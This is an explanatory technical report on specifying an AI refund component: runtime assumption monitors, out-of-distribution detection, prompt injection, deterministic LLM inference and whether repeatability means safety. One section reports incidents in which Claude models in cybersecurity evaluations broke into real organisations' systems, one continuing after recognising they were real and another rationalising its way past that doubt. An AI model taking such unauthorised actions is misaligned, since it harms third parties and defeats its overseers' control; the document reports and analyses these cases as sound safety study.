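A table of attributes doesn't show which regularities in the data a model may safely rely on. Heyn and colleagues address this by including their diagram of causes in the motor in the specification. They drew data requirements from the diagram, which also implies that certain measurements are statistically independent. Vibration, for example, should not depend on the temperature of the room. Software can track the correlation between the two while the motor runs and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. An alarm would mean that the engineers' assumptions about the surroundings no longer hold, perhaps because heat has begun to cause mechanical faults. Heyn and colleagues leave open how reliable such monitors are in practice. The method also depends on engineers knowing the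 causes, which they do for motors, but nobody has a comparable diagram of why customers write what they write.

### Checking assumptions while the component runs

The simplest monitor is a range check. Ordinary code can count the characters in a message and look up whether the order exists without error. Checking that the message is in English is harder because it requires a language classifier, which will make mistakes on messages such as "lamp kaputt, pls refund".

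To check whether inputs resemble known data, engineers have to rely on statistical detectors of unfamiliar input, called out-of-distribution detectors. Delseny and colleagues describe two designs. One measures how far the inputs and outputs in operation have moved from those in training and raises an alert beyond a set distance. The other records which of the model's internal units become active during training and flags patterns that did not occur then. In 2021 they described both as ongoing research, with reliability "not guaranteed".

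A detector has two error rates: the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags and the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses. Even when both rates are low, most alarms can be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will catch 19 unfamiliar messages and raise 49 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms will be genuine. The 95% figure is also less trustworthy than the 5% figure, because testers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic but can measure misses only on the unfamiliar inputs they thought to collect.

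Better engineering can't remove all of these errors. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar ones, and S the set of inputs that the detector flags. Then

Q(S) − P(S) ≤ d(P, Q)

where d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Q(S) is the detection rate and P(S) the rate of false alarms. The inequality follows directly from the definition of d, so it holds for every detector that judges one input at a time. If d is 0.3 and the staff will tolerate 5% false alarms, no such detector can catch more than 35% of the unfamiliar inputs.

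A large d does not make detection certain either, because engineers have to choose S before they know Q. Suppose a faulty batch of lamps ships and every message on Monday reports a cracked shade. Each message looks ordinary, so a detector that checks messages one at a time misses the change. A weekly count of claim types would catch it, which is why A2 refers to shares rather than single messages.

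Some assumptions can fail without any change in the input. Bensalem and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar input is not enough to determine whether the world is still inside the operational design domain. If the shop adopts a new returns policy on 1 October, customers will write the same messages as in September, and analysing those messages will not reveal that the component is applying the old rules. The shop has to compare policy dates instead.

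Once a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over, and in the shop that is a clerk. Delseny and colleagues describe a decision block that switches from a learned controller to a simpler one that performs less well but has much stronger assurance.

### Text written by an adversary

The model receives the shop's policy and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, so it may treat part of the message as an instruction. An attacker who exploits this, which security researchers call prompt injection, breaks the contract's assumption that the input is only data.

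Delseny and colleagues class adversarial inputs as a fault in operation, alongside conditions that differ from those in training, although they leave general cybersecurity out of their study. Unlike fog, which occurs regardless of which pedestrians a detector misses, an adversary can search for failures. An adversary can try many messages and keep the one that works, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary messages can occur every time for the person who has found it. Bounds that assume a fixed distribution T no longer apply, and a detector of unfamiliar text offers limited help, because the adversary can also search for wording that it accepts.

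Bensalem and colleagues cite success rates above 84% for attacks in the Agent Security Bench, a set of security tests for agents. The figure is specific to particular models and attacks, so a software shop shouldn't apply it to its own component. But the shop also shouldn't assume by default that such attacks rarely succeed.

A3 therefore places no condition on the customer's honesty or aims. In the theory of contracts, this makes the specification stronger. Contract C refines contract D if C's assumption holds whenever D's does and every run that satisfies C also satisfies D. A component that meets its guarantee whoever wrote the message can replace one that meets it only for honest customers. The guarantee is harder to meet, however, and the shop can meet it only by limiting what any message can cause.

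Even A3's remaining assumption about the order record can be false. If the record contains a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, customers write part of the record. The shop has to trace each field to its source and classify the note as untrusted.

### A false assumption about isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when an assumption like A4 was false. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking skills in exercises where a model must find information hidden in a fictional computer network. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and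 found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

The developers assumed the environment was isolated and said so in the prompt. Stating the assumption did not make it true, and it did harm because the models believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic lists measures that could have exposed the error, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months.

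It is unclear how much of the blame belongs to the false assumption, because the three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, although it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its planned step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then talked itself back into believing that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended.

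Later evidence weakens that judgement. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had reported another test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken belief that the machines were offline cannot explain the model's actions. In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. If the isolation assumption had been true in the July cases, the models would not have reached real systems, but that would not have made them safe to connect to the internet.

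The review also rested on the assumption that it covered all the relevant transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that the review had missed a separate batch containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, found no further cases.

### When an assumption fails

The specification should also state what the component does when an assumption is false. Customers will think the shop still has obligations to them, even though logically it has none.

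| Assumption | How the shop checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1, operating conditions | Code checks the length, order and website; a classifier checks the language | The message goes to staff without reaching the model |
| A2, likeness to test messages | Code counts claim types each week | The component only drafts decisions until the shop has tested it on the new mix |
| A3, authorship | Engineers trace the source of every field at each software release | The component stops until they have moved the field out of the trusted part |
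| A4, isolation | Before each test, a script tries to reach the payment service and an outside address | If either connection succeeds, the test does not start |
| A5, model version | Code compares the identifier in every reply | The shop discards the reply and sends claims to staff until it has tested the new version |

The shop should test the last column by breaking each assumption on purpose, for example with a German message or a wrong identifier. Anthropic has added a similar test, a deliberately misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems.

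Sending claims to staff is safe, but it adds to their work. The purpose clause allows the component to escalate at most 50 of the 500 claims that the clerk samples, and the clerk should draw those from all the claims that the policy settles, including any in German. If German messages grow to 12% of the total, the component will escalate about 60 of the sampled claims for that reason alone and miss its target, even though it satisfied its contract each time. The shop will then have to extend the component to German or hire more clerks.

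## What deterministic output means and how it is achieved

The same claim can get two different decisions even when all five of the shop's assumptions hold. Suppose the component decides to refund £40 for the cracked lampshade, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the shop. The shop's software automatically resends the request, and this time the component escalates the claim to a clerk, even though the model version and every character of the request are the same. The shop complains that the component isn't deterministic, the vendor answers that its server is, and they may both be right.

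A component is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and the definition must list everything that counts as input. People who disagree about whether a system is deterministic are usually counting different things as input.

### Five meanings of "deterministic"

In the weakest sense, any trained model is deterministic once its developers stop changing it, because it is then a fixed mathematical function. A language model's function only scores the possible next tokens. The surrounding software may still choose among them at random, so a customer can get different replies to the same prompt.

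A server is deterministic from run to run if repeating exactly the same work gives a bit-for-bit identical result. That work includes everything the server is processing at the time. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and no customer can repeat a whole batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a server that is deterministic for its operator can therefore still be unpredictable for each of its users.

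Users therefore usually want batch invariance, which means that a request's result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt and s is the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. M is the model, D is the hardware and software that run it, and T is a set of tuning values that the operator chooses in advance. B is the state of the batch, including the other requests and any results the server has kept from earlier ones. The output y is batch-invariant if changing only B never changes y.

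Run-to-run determinism requires equal outputs only when B is the same as well. Consistency across hardware would require equal outputs even when D changes, and consistency across model versions would require them even when M changes. Developers release new versions to change some of the answers, so an owner who needs the old answers has to keep the old version.

Common claims about determinism often cover less than a buyer would expect:

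| Claim | What stays the same | What can still change the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "A neural network is just a function" | The formula for the scores | Random draws and rounding |
| "The server is deterministic" | The result of repeating a whole batch | Other customers' requests |
| "We set the temperature to 0" | The rule that the top-scoring token wins | Anything that alters the scores |
| "We use a fixed seed" | The random numbers | Anything that alters the scores |
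| "We run in batch-invariant mode" | The result under any load, if the mode works for this model | New hardware, software or weights |
| "We pinned the model version" | The weights | Load, hardware and serving software |

### From a rounding error to a different decision

Computers store fractions and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. The order of additions can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 from so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

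A machine that keeps only three significant digits shows the effect on a smaller scale. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 three times still leaves 1,000. If it instead adds the first 4 to 1,000, adds the other two 4s to each other, and then combines the results, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms. Graphics processors (GPUs) compute these sums with small programs called kernels. The serving software chooses the kernel, and how it divides each sum, to suit the batch size. A large batch has enough requests to keep the whole GPU busy, so one processor core can compute a whole sum from start to end. In a small batch, several cores may share a sum and then add their partial results. In the three-digit example, adding from start to end gives 1,000, and adding partial results gives 1,010.

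Other customers thus affect a reply through the load they create, but the content of their requests seems to make no difference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) varied the other requests in the batch, and their wording did not change the first request's result in any experiment.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the kernels that compute a language model's reply normally add numbers in a fixed order, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. The lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that replies vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Later work found exceptions. Cankaya traced one to kernels for certain models whose weights developers had compressed into integers, where the cores do add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego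 and colleagues (2026) found another on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. With the default routine for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, the same prompt got different replies even when it was alone in the batch, for reasons they did not establish.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help, because it only makes the software take the token with the highest score, and rounding has already affected the scores by then. Qi and colleagues recorded a case on the H100 in which, at the 280th step of a reply, one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and a different token then had the highest score. Their experiments used a 16-bit number format that has no value between those two, so the smallest possible change in that score changed the text.

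A fixed seed has the same weakness. In the earlier example, "approve" had a probability of about 66.52% at temperature 1. Suppose the software approves whenever the random number is below 0.6652, and the seed produces 0.6651. If rounding lowers the probability to 66.50%, the result changes from "approve" to "deny". A server must also keep each request's random numbers separate from those of other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used open-source serving engine. The replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

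Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under ordinary load, with replies of 512 tokens. The first few hundred tokens often matched, and some replies matched completely. After the first difference, however, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and collected replies of 1,000 tokens. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. At token 103, where the replies gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After further splits, there were 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

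Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often such differences matter. Xin and colleagues came closer to measuring this by giving two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under light, heavy and extreme load. Changing only the load altered the text of 790 replies from the smaller model, but the final answer to only 33 problems (2.5%). For the larger model, it altered the text of 484 replies and 16 final answers. Qi and colleagues cite a test closer to the refund component, because the output was an instruction for other software to carry out. Changing the arrangement of the batch produced a different function call for 2 of 188 requests.

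### Fixing the order of additions

An operator could avoid all effects of load by processing each request alone, but batching is one of the main ways a server uses a GPU efficiently. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which always add up a request's numbers in the same order. Three operations in a language model need these kernels: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model.

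For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to choose one way of dividing the work and use it for every batch size. Attention is harder, because the sums grow with the length of the text and one core may take too long to compute them. Ordinary kernels divide the text evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the GPU busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250. A different load would change the number of pieces and move the boundaries. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece, for example at 256 tokens, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

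With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown in a separate test, in which a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than on the ordinary server.

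SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, have since added modes based on this idea. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on the two large models they tested. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found mismatches in both on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. In one configuration of vLLM's mode, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed. None of 90 matched when the server cut a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, as servers do to balance their work. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and one of the attention kernels changed its method depending on the longest text in the batch. A setting that works for one model can therefore fail for another, so the shop has to test the model it uses.

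Xin and colleagues argue that existing deterministic modes are slower than necessary because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but output can still vary because the software that chooses among them bases its choice on the batch. Their system, Detent, analyses that software to find the few values through which the batch can affect the choice, and fixes them before the server starts. On their two main models, Detent fixed three values for attention, three for combining results from several GPUs and, on one model, three more. Replies took 4% to 17% longer per token than on an ordinary server, whereas the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

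The fixed values are the T in their formula, so retuning the server may change its replies, but leaving it untuned may make it slower. In the worst case they measured, values chosen for short chats made a server processing long documents more than four times as slow as a properly tuned one.

### Checking tokens and taking them back

Gond and colleagues leave the fast kernels alone and correct their results. Their system, LLM-42, works as follows:

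1. The server reads the customer's prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It writes the next tokens with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch it has at the time, and holds them back from the customer.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in a checking pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, the order of additions doesn't either.
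4. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, plus the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass and continues.

The fifth step is necessary because two calculations can produce the same token from slightly different numbers, and that difference could change a later token. Every checking pass releases at least one token, so the process cannot get stuck.

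Checking many tokens at once uses the GPU efficiently, but one disagreement can waste a lot of work. The server had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with 32 tokens per check, and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

A major advantage of this method is that its overhead applies only to requests that need repeatable output. In one test, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, whereas LLM-42 kept it at 911. A vendor could let customers choose deterministic output for each request, and Gond and colleagues built such a setting into their system. The refund component could then request deterministic output while a chatbot on the same server ran without it.

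This advantage shrinks as more requests need deterministic output. Gond and colleagues reported that LLM-42 usually beat SGLang's deterministic mode in throughput even when every request had to be deterministic. Xin and colleagues later moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, on which the built-in deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as before. In their tests with every request deterministic, LLM-42's typical response time was about four to five times that of their own system, Detent. They were testing a competitor, but they checked that their copy of LLM-42 ran within about 1% of the original's speed in the main test.

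### Splitting a model across several GPUs

Operators often divide a large model among several GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the server adds the parts. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition within each GPU, but the number of GPUs still determines how the sum is divided.

One GPU might add four terms, a, b, c and d, as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs would calculate (a + b) and (c + d) separately and then add the results. These two orders gave 1,000 and 1,010 in the three-digit example. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* by making every arrangement of GPUs follow the same tree of additions. Even a single GPU must calculate (a + b) + (c + d), and four GPUs holding one term each must combine them in the same pairs.

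The tests ran mathematics problems on Qwen3-8B with fixed seeds in 12 configurations, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. On one set of problems, ordinary kernels gave 12 different replies to each problem, one for every configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87 different replies per problem, and adding the tree reduced it to 1. Replies took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary kernels.

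A vendor that moves a model from two GPUs to four to handle Christmas traffic can therefore change the shop's refund decisions, even if the model stays the same and runs in a batch-invariant mode. The shop can guard against this by using special kernels or by requiring the number of GPUs to stay fixed.

### Fixing the shape of the batch

The other way to control the order of additions is to give ordinary kernels a batch that always has the same shape. The *CoRun* system (2026) processes each prompt alone, then generates the replies in a batch with a fixed number of slots, filling empty ones with dummy data. *CoRun* reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. The system works best on a busy server where every request must be repeatable.

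Qi and colleagues designed their system, BlockLock, to avoid processing prompts one at a time. In the main version, the server sorts prompts into classes by length and pads each one to the maximum length for its class. It then processes a fixed number of prompts together, as rows of a table, with the request that needs protection always in the same row. The table's dimensions stay the same even when the other prompts change, so the kernels keep adding in the same order. When only one request needs a full reply, a second version joins all the prompts into one long row, with the protected prompt at the end and dummy tokens filling any unused space.

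Qi and colleagues state three conditions that together guarantee identical scores for the protected request:

- The request keeps the same shape and position, and no other request's text can enter its calculation.
- Every operation gives the same bits when the server repeats it at that shape.
- The stored results from reading the prompt pass unchanged to the stage that writes the reply.

The default attention routine on the H100 broke the second condition, so it had to be switched off. Controlling the batch is not enough when an operation can give different results on the same batch.

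BlockLock was tested on five models and three types of GPU, with each request repeated ten times alongside different requests in the batch. All pairs of replies matched with BlockLock, compared with 52.59% with ordinary padding. In groups of four requests, the main version of BlockLock took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than ordinary vLLM on average, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. The slowdown depends heavily on how evenly the prompts fit their class. In one group that needed a lot of padding, a version built on the PyTorch library took 43.5% longer than its ordinary counterpart.

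BlockLock offers a narrower guarantee than batch invariance, because the number of requests in a group has to stay the same. A refund claim that arrives alone must wait for others or be grouped with dummy rows. *CoRun* has a similar weakness, since most of its slots are empty on a quiet server. That probably explains why an imitation of it took more than three times as long as BlockLock in tests with only four requests, although *CoRun* reports large gains under heavy load.

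The performance loss from determinism varies widely with the model, the software version and the load. For SGLang's deterministic mode alone, Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss in throughput, and Zhang and colleagues found that replies took 10% to 33% longer. Xin and colleagues found that large models took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as normal per token, in tests that included servers close to their limit. A team planning for repeatable output therefore needs to measure the loss on its own traffic.

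### Proving that a server is deterministic

Testing can compare only the runs that someone thought to try, so Qin and colleagues wrote a formal definition of deterministic inference and built an engine, Vosti, to satisfy it.

Their definition compares any two runs on the same model and deployment. If both runs have the same prompt and initial sampling state, the shorter output must exactly match the beginning of the longer one. For example, if one run has produced 50 tokens and the other 80, the first 50 must match, and the scores used to choose them must be bit-for-bit identical. The definition covers every way a server might vary its work, including splitting prompts and reusing stored results, without referring to batches. It doesn't require the server to finish a reply or to give a correct one.

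The proof has two parts. Qin and colleagues verified the engine, which schedules requests and manages the memory, using Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The engine stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, and the central step of the proof shows that each stored result always equals what the engine would get by recalculating it from the start of the text. Each step the engine takes preserves this equality, so it holds however many requests arrive and finish. They also built a second tool for the kernels, which shows that a request goes through the same operations in the same order whether it is alone or in a batch.

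This guarantee is much stronger than a test report, but it relies on the unproved correctness of the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the GPU itself, and the translation of statements between the two parts of the proof. Qin and colleagues also ran tests on seven models, and all 5,488 comparisons matched bit for bit. The engine needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of program. Most companies could not write that much, but they could use an engine that someone else had verified.

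Vosti generated replies 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' ordinary modes. Its determinism guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the number format, the compiler or the type of GPU.

### Sameness across hardware

Two GPUs of the same model normally produce the same results. Cankaya ran the same work on different NVIDIA A100 cards from two hosting companies and got bit-identical results. Different GPU models can produce different results even with the same software, because the order of additions depends partly on the chip. The effects of software updates are harder to predict. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to an early version 12 changed the numbers inside an AI model by 1% to 5%, while a later update from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100.

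Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how an auditor could check what a model computed. The auditor doesn't need a batch-invariant server. They can repeat the calculation exactly if they know the GPU model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among GPUs, every software version and the batch size at each step, as long as no kernel adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

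The auditor can check a past calculation without using the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPU models, and it matched their results bit for bit on a small language model. But an A100 and an H100 can still give different answers, so a company whose vendor uses both may get different decisions on the same claim.

### A determinism clause for the refund component

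A project document might simply say:

> Outputs shall be deterministic.

Nobody can test this sentence. If the lampshade claim gets £40 the first time and goes to a clerk the second, the vendor can say the input was different because the server was busier. Even if a hundred attempts give the same reply, the tester doesn't know whether the promise covers next week's software update. It is also unclear whether a reason that begins "Your lamp arrived damaged" is the same output as one that begins "The lamp was damaged on arrival".

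The shop can avoid that last problem by asking for less. Its payment software uses only the decision and the amount, and the results on mathematics problems suggest that these will vary much less often than the wording. A better clause would be:

> Two requests are identical if they contain the same instructions, returns policy, claim date, order record and customer's message, character for character, and both set the temperature to 0 and the maximum reply to 300 tokens. A deployment consists of the model weights and their number format, the GPU model, the number of GPUs and how they share the model, and the versions and settings of the serving software, its libraries and its kernels. Any change to these starts a new deployment. Within one deployment, identical requests get the same decision and amount, regardless of what other requests the server is processing or what results it has stored.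 The wording of the reason may differ. Before each new deployment, and every month after that, the shop sends 200 test claims 20 times each, at different hours over a week. The component fails if any claim gets two different decisions or amounts.

The claim date is on the list because a policy with a time limit can rightly give a different answer a month later. The date has to be a field that the shop fills in once, because if the shop's code inserted the current time into every request, no two requests would be identical and the component could never break the clause. If the shop later raises the temperature, it must add the seed to the list and make sure each request has its own random numbers.

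Passing the test is only modest evidence. Suppose that one claim gets a different decision in 8 of every 1,000 attempts, the same proportion as the replies that said "New York City", and that attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts reveal the difference is

1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 15%

The shop would need 373 attempts for a 95% chance. If five of the 200 claims are this unstable, the whole test has about a 55% chance of exposing at least one. The shop can improve those odds by choosing claims whose two highest-scoring decisions are almost tied, if the vendor reveals the scores.

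The harder problem is that the shop controls only the first paragraph of the clause. It rents its model, so the vendor decides which GPUs to use, how many requests to process together and when to update the software. Assumption A5 covers the model version, but a version identifier need not include any information about the server. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the output of hosted services varies in practice even at temperature 0. Before accepting the clause, the shop therefore has to find a promise in the vendor's terms that covers load and changes to the deployment, and it cannot rely on a "seed" or "temperature" setting instead.

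If the vendor makes no such promise, the shop can run an open-weight model itself on an engine it has tested for batch invariance. The shop then controls everything on the list, but it must also maintain the server.

A cheaper option is to use ordinary code to save each reply with the complete request. When an identical request arrives, the shop returns the saved reply without calling the model. This would have solved the problem with the lampshade if the first reply had reached the shop before the connection failed. If that reply was lost, the shop had nothing saved, and the model would have to generate a new one. The monthly test also has to bypass the saved replies, because otherwise it wouldn't test the model.

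Saved replies also serve as a record of past decisions after the vendor retires the model. If a customer disputes an October decision the following March, the shop may be unable to run the old version again. It can then show what the component decided, and on what information, only if it saved both the input and the reply.

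## Whether deterministic output is safer output

Saving replies or fixing the order of additions can ensure that the lampshade claim gets the same decision twice, but if the first decision wrongly denies the claim, the second will too. Buyers often ask for deterministic output because they expect it to be safe, so the shop needs to know how much safety its determinism clause provides.

### Determinism and four properties that resemble it

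An output is correct if the specification permits it. A component is predictable if a person can foresee its output without running it. It is consistent if inputs that mean the same get outputs that mean the same, and robust if small changes to an input leave the result alone. A component can have one of these properties and lack another:

| Example | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A hash function, which scrambles any text into a short code | Determinism | Predictability |
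| A component that denies every claim | Predictability | Correctness |
| A component that decides every claim rightly but words the reason differently each time | Correctness | Determinism |
| A rule that accepts a return on day 30 and rejects it on day 31, however the customer describes it | Consistency | Robustness |
| A component that ignores typing errors but treats "cracked" and "in two pieces" differently | Robustness | Consistency |

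The 30-day rule lacks robustness for a good reason: a time limit has to fall somewhere. A robustness clause therefore has to list the changes that should not affect the output.

Vendors and researchers use these words in other senses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" for getting the same result from repeated runs, and "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An airline agent that rightly approves a refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that wrongly denies it every time scores 1.

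### From "deterministic" to "safe"

Written out, the argument for determinism as a safety measure has three premises:

1. The component gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
2. Testers have checked its outputs for a set of inputs and found them right.
3. Users send only inputs from that set.
4. So users get right outputs.

The reasoning is valid, and sometimes all the premises are true. If a program sorts the same 200 product names into categories every night, a person can check the 200 answers once and a deterministic component will keep giving them. (A saved list would do the same job.)

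The second premise fails when testers check whether answers repeat instead of whether they are correct. In an example from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), the correct answer was 1992. At temperature 1, Google's Gemini answered 1875, give or take 5. At temperature 0, it answered 1870 every time, which was consistent but still off by 122.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, compared the consistency of two gates' verdicts with their correctness. A gate is a model-based check that allows a banking assistant's proposed action, blocks it or holds it for review. The generative gate has a language model write out its verdict, while the typed-choice gate picks one from a fixed list. Each gate judged 108 invented situations three times, and explicit rules determined the correct verdict for each situation.

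| | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of repeats giving the most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

Choosing the more repeatable gate would have meant choosing the one that was wrong almost half the time. That gate allowed none of the forbidden actions, but it allowed 36 of the 108 actions for which necessary evidence was missing. The study could not rule out that the vendors' servers had reused some stored replies, so the repeat rates may overstate how repeatable both gates were.

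The third premise is false for nearly every component that deals with the public. The shop's determinism clause never requires two customers to get the same output, because no two customers have the same order record. It covers only requests that the shop's software resends and claims that a tester repeats. For everything else, the shop depends on consistency and robustness.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats safety as depending on both how often violations happen and what they cause. An error count alone doesn't settle how safe a component is, because refunding a customer £1 too much and paying £400 for a £40 lamp each count as one error.

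### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose component X errs at random on 1% of its runs, independently each time, whatever the input. Component Y is deterministic and always errs on a fixed 1% of inputs. A test that sends each claim once can't tell them apart, but they behave very differently when someone repeats a request:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in single runs | 1% | 1% |
| No right reply in up to three tries, with a perfect checker | 0.01³, or one in a million | 1% |
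| At least one error in 100 runs of one input | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% | 0% for 99% of inputs, 100% for the rest |

Y's error rate depends on its users. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the failure probability of a fixed model f as

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), over all inputs x

where Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The model contributes no randomness, so all the chance is in which inputs arrive. If the messages that Y gets wrong become three times as common, its error rate rises to 3% although Y has not changed. X stays at 1%.

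Real components make both kinds of error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part, and measures variance as a share of the total. Y scores 0 on this measure. For X, using squared error, the squared bias is 0.01² = 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so X scores 0.99.

The share matters because repeated attempts reduce only the errors that come from variance. Without a checker, the shop could run X three times and take the majority decision, which would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Doing the same with Y wouldn't help, because its three replies would be identical.

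The checker protects customers more than the retries do, despite the one-in-a-million figure for X. With a perfect checker, no wrong reply from either component reaches a customer, and retries only reduce the clerk's workload. Out of 10,000 claims, Y leaves about 100 for a clerk and X leaves almost none. If the checker misses one wrong reply in ten, X and Y each give a wrong reply to about 0.1% of customers, because X stops retrying once a wrong reply passes the check. The shop has a perfect checker only for rules such as the limit on the amount, not for the whole returns policy.

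### What repeatability is good for

Determinism is most useful to the people who maintain a component. When a customer reports a wrong decision from Y, an engineer can reproduce the error by sending the same request once. With X, reproducing it takes 100 attempts on average. Gond and colleagues add that some bugs in serving software appear only with particular batches, and that deterministic inference helps developers isolate them.

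Regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, also need repeatable output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, even though the software always chose the most likely token. If the shop rewrote its prompt and accuracy fell by 5%, it could not tell whether the prompt or the server had caused the drop.

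How stable a component looks also depends on how many times each test is run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10%. All k runs agree with probability 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A vendor can therefore make the same system look more stable by running each test fewer times.

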